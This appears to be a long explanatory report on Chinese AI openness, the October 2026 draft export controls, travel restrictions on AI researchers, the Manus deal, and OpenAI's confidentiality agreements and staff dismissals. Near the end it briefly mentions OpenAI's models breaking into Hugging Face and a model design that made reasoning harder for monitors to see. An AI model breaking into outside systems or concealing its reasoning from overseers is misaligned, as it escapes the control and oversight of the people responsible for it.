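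If 4 of 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets an A of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Because DeepSeek compared answers within a group, it didn't need to train a second large model to estimate the expected score. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

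In February 2025 DeepSeek also released some of the software behind its models, including tools for moving data between parts of a model that run on different chips. Outsiders can run the models, change them and reuse the methods, but they cannot rebuild either model exactly. They also cannot search the training data for copyrighted books or for answers copied from American models.

### Liang Wenfeng's reasons

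Liang explained his preference for openness in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese business outlet Waves. He argued that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage when a technology is changing quickly, and that it had not stopped others from catching up with OpenAI. He thought DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its staff and the know-how they built together. In his view, the company lost little by publishing, and its engineers found it satisfying to see others follow their work. He called openness more a matter of culture than of commerce, and said DeepSeek would not close its models.

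This is partly a recruitment pitch, but a plausible one, given the complaints from Google DeepMind's scientists about limits on publishing. DeepSeek has also kept its word on its main models so far. That was easier in 2024, when High-Flyer funded the research and Liang had no immediate plans to raise outside money. DeepSeek's latest funding round has grown to 100 billion yuan, according to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026), an article in the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang whose title calls the October proposal an "AI ban". New investors may be less willing than Liang to let competitors sell access to DeepSeek's models without paying DeepSeek.

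### What other Chinese developers release

By October 2026, the most powerful Chinese models included several with public weights and at least one without.

| Developer | Model | Parameters | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Public, under an MIT licence |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Public |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max | More than 2 trillion | Public for an open version |
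| Baidu | ERNIE 5.0 | More than 2 trillion | Closed |

Kimi K3 was the world's largest open model when Moonshot released it in July, according to Science and Technology Daily's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026). It has more than 20 times as many parameters as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

In 2025 Alibaba gave away many smaller Qwen models but sold access to its largest, Qwen3-Max, without releasing the weights. Rong refers to an open version of Qwen3.8-Max, so Alibaba seems to have opened a tier of models it used to keep closed. Baidu released the weights of ERNIE 4.5 in June 2025 but has not released those of the newer ERNIE 5.0.

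Z.ai and MiniMax have also released leading models openly, including Z.ai's GLM-4.5 in July 2025 and MiniMax-M2 that October, both under MIT licences. Moonshot attached one unusual condition to Kimi K2, the predecessor of K3. Companies must display the model's name in any product that uses it and has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. This is less restrictive than Meta's Llama licence, which requires Meta's largest competitors to ask for permission.

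### The export proposal of October 2026

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In August 2020, while the American government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, China added personalised recommendation methods to the catalogue. This gave the Chinese government a say in any sale. In Announcement No. 48, the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed 40 additions, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The draft would prohibit the export of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict the other 26, according to China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026).

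The main AI entries, as Chinese news reports describe the announcement's annex, are as follows:

| Technology | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | Models trained on China's "core data" | Models trained on "important data", or past any one of three thresholds for size and ability |
| Agents | High-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Other agents past set performance thresholds |
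| Hacking | AI that creates and alters malicious code | AI-assisted searches for software flaws |
| Chips and computing clusters | None | Designs for advanced AI and memory chips; methods for running clusters of 10,000 or more AI chips |

"Core data" and "important data" are categories from China's data security law, and core data is the more sensitive because it bears on national security and the foundations of the economy. The export ban depends on what data a developer trained a model on, so it would cover a small, weak model trained on core data but not a much stronger one trained on ordinary web pages. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes an expert who blurred this point by saying that "core large models" fall into the prohibited category, which sounds like a ban on exporting China's best models. Since Chinese developers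 don't publish their training data, outsiders can't predict which models the ban would cover.

The thresholds for agents are more precise. According to Rong, an agent's planning technology would need a licence if it could break a task into at least 20 steps with 80% accuracy and complete 90% of the steps. A system could also need one if it coordinated at least 60 agents at once or chose correctly among 200 or more outside tools. A company can probably test its own product against these engineering measures.

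The hacking entries are harder to apply because a general-purpose model can be good at writing malicious code even if its developer never intended that. If officials extended the ban on AI that creates such code to general models, it could greatly affect open releases.

### How powerful a model has to be

A language model would be restricted if it used at least 10²⁶ calculations, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's ten most capable models. The same calculation threshold appears in California's SB 53, which uses it to define a frontier model, and in an American export rule of January 2025, which covered closed weights but not open ones. The Trump administration dropped the export rule before companies had to comply.

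The standard estimate of the computing used in training is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters that work on each token and D is the number of tokens. Each parameter takes part in about two calculations to make a prediction and four more to work out how to improve it. For DeepSeek-V3:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

This is about a thirtieth of the threshold. The estimate is also a rough check on DeepSeek's figures. The company reported 2.66 million chip-hours for pretraining, so each chip would have averaged about 340 trillion calculations a second. That is roughly a third of an H800's top speed in standard 16-bit arithmetic, which is believable for a large training run. At that rate, DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would have needed four and a half years to reach 10²⁶, compared with 54 days for V3's pretraining.

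V3 was also well below 2 trillion parameters. An efficient developer is therefore most likely to meet the third condition, the global ranking. R1 reached the top ten on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, soon after its release, despite its modest computing budget. Rong makes the same point about DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is below the size threshold but among the world's top ten.

The ranking is also the hardest condition to plan for. A company knows its model's parameter count before training, but it may not know the model's rank until other people have used it. Leaderboards rank models differently, and a model can drop out of the top ten because a foreign competitor releases a better one.

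### Selling access, giving away weights and transferring control

The proposal's rules vary greatly depending on how a model is taken abroad. The table combines the announcement with the ministry's explanation, as reported by the state news agency Xinhua in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026).

| What the company does with restricted technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, app, website or online software | No export licence |
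| Puts a lightweight version on users' devices | No export licence |
| Shares technology that is already public through an open release or academic paper | No export licence |
| Makes an open release | Automatic licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | May qualify for an automatic licence |
| Installs the model on other organisations' computers abroad | Ordinary licence |
| Sells the technology, or control of it, to a foreign owner | Ordinary licence |

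None of the automatic licences would rescue a prohibited technology, since companies may not export one at all.

The government has not restricted API access, the route that American developers complain about most. Under its proposal, a foreign competitor could query a restricted model like any other customer. Xie and Huang report that the ministry's test is whether the restricted technology itself moves from China to another country.

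That test does not explain why an open release gets easier treatment than a private sale. Baidu would probably need an ordinary licence to install ERNIE 5.0 on a foreign bank's computers, but the licence to post the weights publicly would be automatic. Publication spreads the model much further, so the difference makes little sense as a way to keep strong models from foreigners. It makes more sense if the government wants foreigners to build on Chinese models but does not want foreign companies to buy exclusive control of Chinese technology.

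Rong traces the proposal partly to Manus, a Chinese start-up that became known for its AI agent in spring 2025 and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer. In December Meta announced that it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks, and in April 2026 the government prohibited the purchase under its foreign investment rules. Manus abandoned the deal in August. Beijing could evidently stop such a sale without the new catalogue entries, but they would give other companies advance warning.

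The exemption for public technology is also limited, because it probably doesn't cover what a developer hasn't published. Rong concludes that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max would escape any real restriction because their weights are already available. But DeepSeek has published only its weights and many of its methods, not its whole training process. If it sold its unpublished training code to a foreign company, it could hardly argue that the code was already public.

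### Registration has already begun

The export restrictions were still a draft on 16 October, and the public had until 15 November to comment. Fortune's headline, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan Ho-Him, 2026), made them sound final. Only the registration requirement took effect on 16 October. It covers exports that companies had started but not completed, and lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force.

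A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use there, or comes under foreign control. The ministry can require registration in other situations by issuing a notice. The registration form covers the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected value of the deal. It suits a contract between two companies better than an open release, which has no particular recipient and no price.

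The ministry's spokesperson said registration would show officials how much demand there was for such exports and help prevent risks, according to CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The announcement contains no mention of a need for official approval, so registration seems to work as a notice rather than a permit.

Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, reported in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) that DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered, released models openly and licensed them for use abroad within about a week. It did not say which models the companies had registered or how it knew. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) overstated the outcome by calling it an "approval", and noted that people outside China had been using DeepSeek's models all along.

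If the account is accurate, registration did not delay either company for long. But Yuyuan Tantian, which is state-affiliated, published these examples to rebut the claim that China was closing its doors, and had little reason to mention a company that officials had delayed. The two successes are therefore weak evidence of how officials would treat an application they had doubts about.

### Is Beijing closing its open models or licensing them?

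AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) described the proposal as China's latest move to limit transfers of tools it considers vital to national security and to its competition with the United States. The restricted category supports this reading because its ranking condition singles out the best Chinese models. A developer would also have to deal with the ministry before releasing one of these models. Officials could delay an "automatic" licence or attach conditions to it without changing the list of technologies, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill might hold back a model after an informal warning.

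China officially describes the controls as limits that leave most trade alone. The ministry expects "the vast majority" of AI technologies to remain freely exportable, and says companies should be able to make open releases almost as soon as they file the paperwork. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that joint research using overseas resources and work on international standards could also qualify for automatic licences.

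Yuyuan Tantian reports that officials began preparing the draft in the first half of 2026 and consulted leading companies. Two lawyers who took part in the discussions said that officials had adjusted some of the AI entries since an earlier version, and that the published draft reflected many of the companies' concerns. They still wanted clearer instructions on how to comply.

Yuyuan Tantian also argues for openness on safety grounds. Testing a model costs far less than training one, so public weights let universities, small companies and governments look for dangers that only the developer could otherwise find. That is true, but the argument would be stronger if developers let outsiders test a model before deciding whether to publish its weights.

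The account also contrasts China's rules, which it presents as objective and non-discriminatory, with American controls that vary by country. The draft relies mainly on technical measures, but the destination will still matter to some extent, because registration includes it and the government promises extra help with some exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization.

As written, the proposal fits the licensing reading better. It would grant automatic licences to open releases while requiring ordinary ones for private sales, which a government that wanted to end open releases would not do. Open releases would still need a licence, though, and officials could later make it harder to get.

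The best evidence on how they use it would be the ministry's licensing decisions, especially how long it takes to license an open release and whether it ever refuses one. If those decisions stay private, the companies' behaviour would provide some clues. Developers might start building models just below 2 trillion parameters, or continue to release smaller models while keeping those above the thresholds closed. A growing delay between a model's API launch and the release of its weights would also be a warning sign.

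Commercial pressure could produce some of the same changes. According to Rong, Moonshot plans to list its shares in Hong Kong in early 2027. It may come to prefer selling access to K3's successors over giving them away. If developers closed their models both above and below the thresholds, commercial pressure would be the more likely cause. If they closed only the models that needed a licence, the controls would be a more likely cause, although those models would also be the most valuable to sell.

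## Who restricts where AI researchers may travel?

The Chinese government has been fairly relaxed about open model weights, and its October 2026 export proposal would still let companies release them. It has been much stricter with the people who build the models. In early 2025, officials were advising leading AI researchers not to travel to the United States. By September 2026, they were reportedly requiring some researchers and executives to get permission for any trip abroad, and had begun to require the same of some of their spouses and children.

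News reports often fail to distinguish between a company's own rules, informal advice from officials, bans on particular people, and published law. Only the law is on the public record, and evidence for the other three comes mainly from anonymous sources.

| Date | Restriction | Kind | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of February 2025 | Officials advise AI leaders to avoid the United States and report on their trips | Informal advice | Anonymous sources |
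| March 2025 | DeepSeek staff give up their passports | Company rule, perhaps at officials' request | Anonymous sources |
| March 2026 | Officials forbid two founders of Manus to leave China | Ban on particular people | Three anonymous sources |
| May 2026 | Selected staff at Alibaba, DeepSeek and other private companies need approval to travel | Unpublished official requirement | Anonymous sources |
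| 15 September 2026 | New exit rules take effect | Published law | Official text |
| 28 September 2026 | Some relatives need approval too | Unpublished official requirement | Anonymous sources |

(For the unpublished measures, the dates are those of the first news reports, and the measures may have begun earlier.)

### Advice, then passports

China has for years held the passports of academics, public employees and executives of state-owned companies (Nusca, 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*). In 2025, officials began restricting travel at private AI companies too.

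Chinese officials began by discouraging executives in AI, robotics and other sensitive industries from visiting the United States or its allies unless absolutely necessary, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters summarised in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Anyone who went had to report their plans beforehand and, after returning, tell the authorities what they had done and whom they had met. Nover (2025) adds that the warnings came from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, the home province of DeepSeek's parent company, and that there was no official ban.

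The Journal reported that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, declined an invitation to an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. This is weak evidence of a travel restriction, because he could have had many reasons to stay at home a month after releasing R1. The Journal also reported that the founder of another large AI start-up cancelled a trip to the United States in 2024 after instructions from Beijing. If the second report is right, officials were intervening before R1 made DeepSeek famous.

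In March 2025, The Information published the story about passports, Osawa's *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded*, and other outlets repeated it. NDTV reported that DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, was holding the passports of key employees, especially in research and development, so that they could not leave the country without approval. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* said the rule applied to employees who worked on AI models, and that it was unclear whether the company or the government had ordered it. Officials in Zhejiang were also screening investors before they could meet DeepSeek's managers, so the government was at least closely involved with the company.

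Liang thought DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its staff and their know-how, which engineers take with them when they leave the country. That makes the passport rule seem less odd for a company that regularly publishes its methods.

### How China undid the sale of Manus

In 2026 the Chinese government imposed a travel ban on the founders of Manus, a company that had already left China. Before the move to Singapore in summer 2025, its parent, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, and Chinese state media celebrated Manus as the next DeepSeek, according to the law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). The move involved laying off staff in China, according to a South China Morning Post story reposted by ChinaTechNews.com, *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

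Gordon (2026) suggests in *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* that American rules may have prompted Manus's move to Singapore. Those rules largely bar investment in Chinese AI, and the US Treasury was reportedly examining an earlier funding round that included the Silicon Valley firm Benchmark. As a Singaporean company, Manus could also hope to buy advanced Nvidia chips that American export controls keep out of China.

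Meta acquired the start-up Manus on 29 December 2025 for about $2 billion and said Manus would close its operations in China. Chinese authorities quickly announced a review, noting that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology.

In March 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, summoned two Manus founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, who were both based in Singapore, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible violations of the foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China. Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) attributes this account to the Financial Times, which cited three people with knowledge of the matter. Gordon notes that China routinely stops people from leaving while it considers investigating them, so the ban does not by itself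 point to a special policy for AI.

On 27 April, the NDRC ordered the companies to undo the deal. Its one-sentence decision gave no explanation. The law firm O'Melveny says it was the first time China had reversed a completed purchase under its 2021 rules for reviewing foreign investment. The order referred to the Manus "project" instead of naming a company, which the firm read as a sign that officials did not treat the registration in Singapore as decisive. Officials had also considered other laws, including export controls on technology, but those would not have let them reverse a change of ownership.

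The deal was awkward to undo because Manus's employees had already joined Meta's AI team and early backers such as Tencent had received their share of the money. Meta maintained that the purchase had complied fully with the law, but from the start of June it barred Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Meta also told its own staff to phase out Manus, while Manus's founders looked for $1 billion to buy the company back, as Stan reported in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026).

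Manus announced its return to independence on 11 August. Some users would lose everything they had created with it since the day Meta bought the company, and had until 23 August to make copies. In a blog post quoted in *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026), Manus attributed the loss to "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world".

It is hard to tell how much the travel ban contributed. The NDRC could not easily compel the American buyer or the Singapore-run company that its order was aimed at, but two founders were within its reach. Meta also had its own reasons not to defy Beijing, since Chinese companies buy a lot of its advertising. Either way, Chinese founders who live abroad now have to consider that officials who invite them to a meeting may not let them go home.

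In late April, the NDRC and other agencies also told leading AI companies, including Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance, to refuse American capital unless they had clearance, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. Moonshot was considering moving its legal home back to mainland China.

### Permission to travel

On 26 May 2026, Bloomberg reported that Chinese government agencies had begun requiring people who did advanced AI work at private companies, and whom officials considered strategically important, to get approval from "relevant authorities" before going abroad. The story, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), named Alibaba and DeepSeek as examples and relied on anonymous sources.

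The new requirement is much stricter than the 2025 advice, which concerned travel to the United States and its allies and left the final decision to the traveller. It reportedly covers overseas travel in general, and the traveller has to wait for an answer.

The Next Web also reported that researchers at several companies were handing their passports to their employers because their work might give them access to state or commercial secrets. Companies sometimes presented this as their own policy and sometimes as government guidance. The article deserves some caution because it dates the start of the practice at DeepSeek to 2026, a year too late.

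In a 2026 guide to the new exit rules, Song and Guan, of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, distinguish between an employer keeping travel documents and the state banning someone from leaving. When an employer of public officials keeps their travel documents, that is an internal administrative matter. Border officers enforce a ban only if a competent authority has formally imposed it and notified them. Such an authority can impose a ban even if the employer has given permission to travel. If the same distinction applies at private companies, a DeepSeek engineer could get a passport back from High-Flyer and still be stopped by the state from leaving the country.

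### The exit rules of September 2026

On 31 July, the State Council, China's cabinet, published new rules on leaving and entering the country, which took effect on 15 September. According to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), their aims include protecting travellers' rights and safeguarding "sovereignty, security and development interests". Most of the 19 articles have little to do with AI and cover matters such as safety warnings for tourists, false visa applications and the agencies that arrange travel documents.

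Article 4 is the important one for AI companies. In the official text, published by Xinhua, two conditions have to be met before the commerce ministry or another national department can stop a Chinese citizen from leaving on technology grounds:

- The person has violated rules on export control, the import and export of technology, or similar matters.
- The violation may endanger the country's industrial or technological security.

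The technology ban has no set length, while two other bans in the same article last between six months and three years. One covers document fraud or illegal border crossing, and the other covers crimes abroad that harm national security. Under Article 6, officials must give the person written notice of the facts, reasons, legal basis and ways to appeal, but they may skip this if it could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Since the technology ban concerns a kind of security, officials may often be able to use that exception, and a researcher might first hear of the ban at the airport.

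Lawyers and analysts disagree about how far Article 4 reaches. In *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026), AFP called the rules "sweeping travel restrictions". Song and Guan think this sort of reading goes too far, because the rules create no general system of exit approval and officials may not ban someone merely because of their occupation or employer. CISTEC, a Japanese trade security organisation, reads the article more broadly in an August 2026 note. In its view, Article 4 gives officials a clear legal basis for banning people who may endanger national security, even if they have not broken a particular law such as the one on export controls. It cites the ban on Manus's chief executive as an example.

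The wording favours Song and Guan, because the danger has to result from a violation. Sinocism's English version, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), translates the key phrase as "violates export control, technology import-export administration, or other regulations". But "other regulations" is open-ended, and Song and Guan acknowledge that China's existing exit and entry law already provided a basis for exit bans. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that outsiders will learn how China uses its powers only from actual cases.

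A researcher might also violate the rules unintentionally. Song and Guan advise companies to ask whether a conversation, a laptop, remote access or cloud storage could count as transferring controlled technology abroad. If a conversation counts, so does answering a question after a conference talk. The export proposal of October 2026 would increase the risk by adding more AI technologies to the controlled list.

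Song and Guan recommend that companies check foreign travel as part of their export-control procedures, keep written records, and set clear limits on what staff may discuss. They suggest stricter checks for core technical staff than for people on routine business trips. A cautious company could therefore restrict its own researchers without an official order. The rules also cover Chinese employees of foreign companies, according to a Kyodo report summarised by the Thai site RYT9, so those companies may have to consider this too.

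People need the travel approvals that Bloomberg described in May because of the work they do, even if they have broken no rule. Song and Guan say the September rules do not allow a ban on that ground, so the approvals must rest on some other authority, or on few executives being willing to challenge the requirement.

### Spouses and children

On 28 September, two weeks after the rules took effect, Bloomberg reported that officials had extended the approval requirement to some families. At some AI and chip companies, the spouses and children of executives whose work officials consider vital to national security now need permission even for a short trip. The measure is not a complete ban. Bloomberg's sources did not establish whether it covers every restricted person's family, but they expected the government to add more people over time. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk gives a full summary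 in *怕都跑去美國？* (2026).

According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA, two of the sources said agencies had already told several specialists that their relatives would need approval to travel. Outlets in at least four countries carried the story, but all of them summarised Bloomberg and did not confirm it independently.

A second Newtalk article, *愈管愈寬！* (2026), describes the September rules as the legal basis for the later tightening. They are a doubtful basis for restrictions on relatives, because Article 4 does not mention families, and a researcher's husband who has never handled controlled technology has presumably violated no export rule.

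### How many people, and who chooses them?

Nobody outside the Chinese government seems to know how many people need permission. In March 2025, DeepSeek had about 130 employees and High-Flyer about 200. Those figures put a rough upper limit on how many passports had been handed over at that stage, but reporters did not establish the actual number. The Next Web describes controls growing to cover "several thousand researchers" but gives no source for the figure.

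The selection criteria are also unclear. Nusca notes that the approvals reported in May covered founders, researchers and executives, but that it was not known whether seniority or type of work decided who was included. The difference matters because a rule based on seniority might cover a few dozen people at each company, while one based on access to training methods could include junior engineers.

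Reporters have not found out how often officials refuse travel requests. An official refusal rate would understate the effect of the restrictions, because people who expect a refusal, or who don't want to draw attention to themselves, will not ask. A better measure would be the number of trips that researchers at these companies make now compared with 2024, but neither the companies nor the government has an obvious reason to publish it.

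### Why restrict travel at all?

The Journal's sources gave two reasons for the original advice: Chinese experts might reveal confidential information about the country's progress, and the United States or an ally might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. In China's view, Canada had done something similar when it detained a Huawei executive at Washington's request during Donald Trump's first term. The Decoder adds a third concern, that American companies might acquire valuable technology.

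Fear of detention explains the 2025 advice well, since officials singled out the United States and its allies. It poorly explains why travel to any country would require approval. Preventing leaks is a better explanation, particularly for people who know unpublished training methods. But a determined employee can send a method from Hangzhou in an encrypted message, so a travel rule mainly prevents careless leaks, such as a remark over dinner at a conference.

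A travel rule is much more effective at keeping people. A company abroad can hire an engineer only if the engineer can get there, and Manus had shown officials how a whole team could move. According to InternetUA's summary of Bloomberg, the Manus sale increased officials' worries about losing both technology and talent. The rule's extension to families best fits this explanation, because most spouses know nothing about training models, but a researcher is less likely to stay abroad if their family cannot follow. The second Newtalk article reports outside speculation that officials present the family rule as a matter of personal safety but really want to prevent whole families from leaving for good. The government has not explained the rule in public.

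### What the curbs may cost China

The curbs most directly harm research, because scientists use conferences to hear about unpublished work, find collaborators and learn which ideas other groups have tried without success. The Next Web argues that the curbs complicate the international collaboration that has been a strength of Chinese academic AI. This is plausible, but The Next Web doesn't measure the effect, and Chinese developers were still releasing some of the world's strongest open models in the second half of 2026.

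Recruitment may suffer more. Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, told the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent, according to Nusca. Bloomberg argued that ambitious researchers who know that success will bring travel restrictions have a reason to leave early, before they become important enough for officials to notice. Gordon similarly argues that founders who saw what happened to Manus may set up abroad from the start, in which case China would lose them before they had built anything worth protecting.

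Migration figures are not yet enough to establish whether Beijing's travel curbs have kept AI researchers in China. The Next Web reports that the movement of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, but the curbs began only around 2025, and American visa policy and better jobs in China could account for much of the decline.

### American companies and foreign staff

An American developer can set rules for its staff, but it can't have them stopped at the border. OpenAI described some security measures in 2024, and anonymous sources attributed others to it in 2025, such as stricter staff vetting. These measures control whom the company hires and what employees can see, and none required staff to get permission to travel. They are only one company's known measures, though, and other companies may have travel rules they keep private. In its 2026 security levels, RAND recommends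 strict policies on international travel for companies that want to protect their algorithmic secrets from leading state agencies. A company could enforce such a policy by, for instance, not allowing work laptops abroad or dismissing people who ignored it, but an employee who resigned would be free to travel.

American law also bars companies such as OpenAI from excluding people because of their nationality. Excluding Chinese researchers would in any case cut companies off from much of the field's top talent. By some measures, China was producing almost half of the world's top AI researchers in 2024, according to the New York Times article reprinted by The Star. Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, preferred to hire the best people and manage the risks, which in practice means judging individuals by their conduct and limiting what each can access.

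American law can still keep Chinese researchers out of international science. In late March 2026, NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, banned submissions from Chinese companies under US sanctions, after legal advice that accepting them might be unlawful. Chinese organisations called for a boycott, and NeurIPS quickly reversed the decision and blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers, Gordon reports. During the ban, a researcher at a sanctioned Chinese company might have needed Beijing's permission to attend a conference that would not accept their paper. Because the conference's rule was public, the people it affected could organise against it, which is not an option for a researcher whose government refuses a trip in private.

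## What may staff say, and what must companies disclose?

An American developer can make its employees promise not to talk about their work. A confidentiality agreement protects the company's secrets. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even when the critic reveals nothing secret. OpenAI's rules are the best documented, mainly because its former employees have repeatedly challenged them in public.

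### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign or later broke the agreement could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, left without signing. He expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

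Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents that weakened this defence. Altman had signed the papers that gave OpenAI power over former employees' equity, though he may not have read the clause closely, and other executives had signed exit documents containing the threat.

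Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the ban on criticism. The ban remained only where OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. The evidence for this episode is unusually good because it includes the documents and the company's own admission. The episode also makes former employees' silence before May 2024 harder to interpret, since they might have stayed quiet only to keep their equity.

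Staff were still bound by confidentiality after the release. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories called OpenAI reckless without giving many details. That was a fair criticism of the letter as evidence, but the agreements could explain the missing details.

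That summer, anonymous whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal regulators. OpenAI replied that its policies protected such disclosures, and in October 2024 it published its policy on raising concerns. The policy allows employees to report problems to managers, an anonymous hotline or directly to a government agency, and OpenAI promises not to retaliate. It does not give employees a general right to take confidential information to journalists or outside researchers.

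Employees who followed the rules could still find them too strict. Miles Brundage, who led a team preparing for AGI, left that same month after more than six years. Fortune (2024) reported his complaint that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research. The complaint is more credible than an anonymous one because he made it under his own name and was leaving on good enough terms to announce his departure himself.

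### Why did OpenAI dismiss Aschenbrenner?

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, some time after he had sent the board his memo about weak security. According to The Decoder's summary of a report by The Information, the company fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information. The report also placed the dismissals in the aftermath of a power struggle, because Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023.

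Aschenbrenner disputes that he leaked anything important. He says he shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he had removed sensitive material before sharing it. He said that when he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He also said the company had told him that his memo to the board was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to it.

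The two sides could agree about what he shared and still disagree about whether it was a leak. A company's private estimate of when it will build AGI helps rivals decide how fast to spend money, but safety researchers also need that kind of information to decide what to work on. Outsiders haven't seen the document, so they can't judge whether OpenAI applied an ordinary rule or looked for an excuse.

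### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

The trouble reportedly began on 1 September, when The Information published an article about Astra. According to Free Press Journal, which relied on the Wall Street Journal's reporting, the article described a design that improved the model's performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI treated this as a possible leak and looked for the source. Its security team called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. It suspected them of passing details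 of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, adds that OpenAI reportedly found disappearing messages turned on in those chats.

OpenAI has said much less in public. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that the researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information. OpenAI told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It did not describe the violations.

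The researchers answered in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, published on 8 October, and in posts on X. Each reported a different reason for the dismissal.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing |
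| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, she had asked it to remove the access, and she reported the mistake within minutes |

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni also denied being the source for The Information. They argued that they had no motive, because the article undermined their attempt to get several companies to limit designs that make models harder to monitor. This argument is reasonable as far as the article is concerned, but it doesn't establish what they told Greenblatt.

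The part about METR is particularly hard to settle. Korbak wrote that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was making up its policies as it went along. If so, he could have followed the rules as he understood them and still upset executives who understood them differently. Forlini reported that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR. But NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) paraphrased OpenAI as saying that the mishandling of information "went beyond" the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was at least part of the complaint. METR declined to comment.

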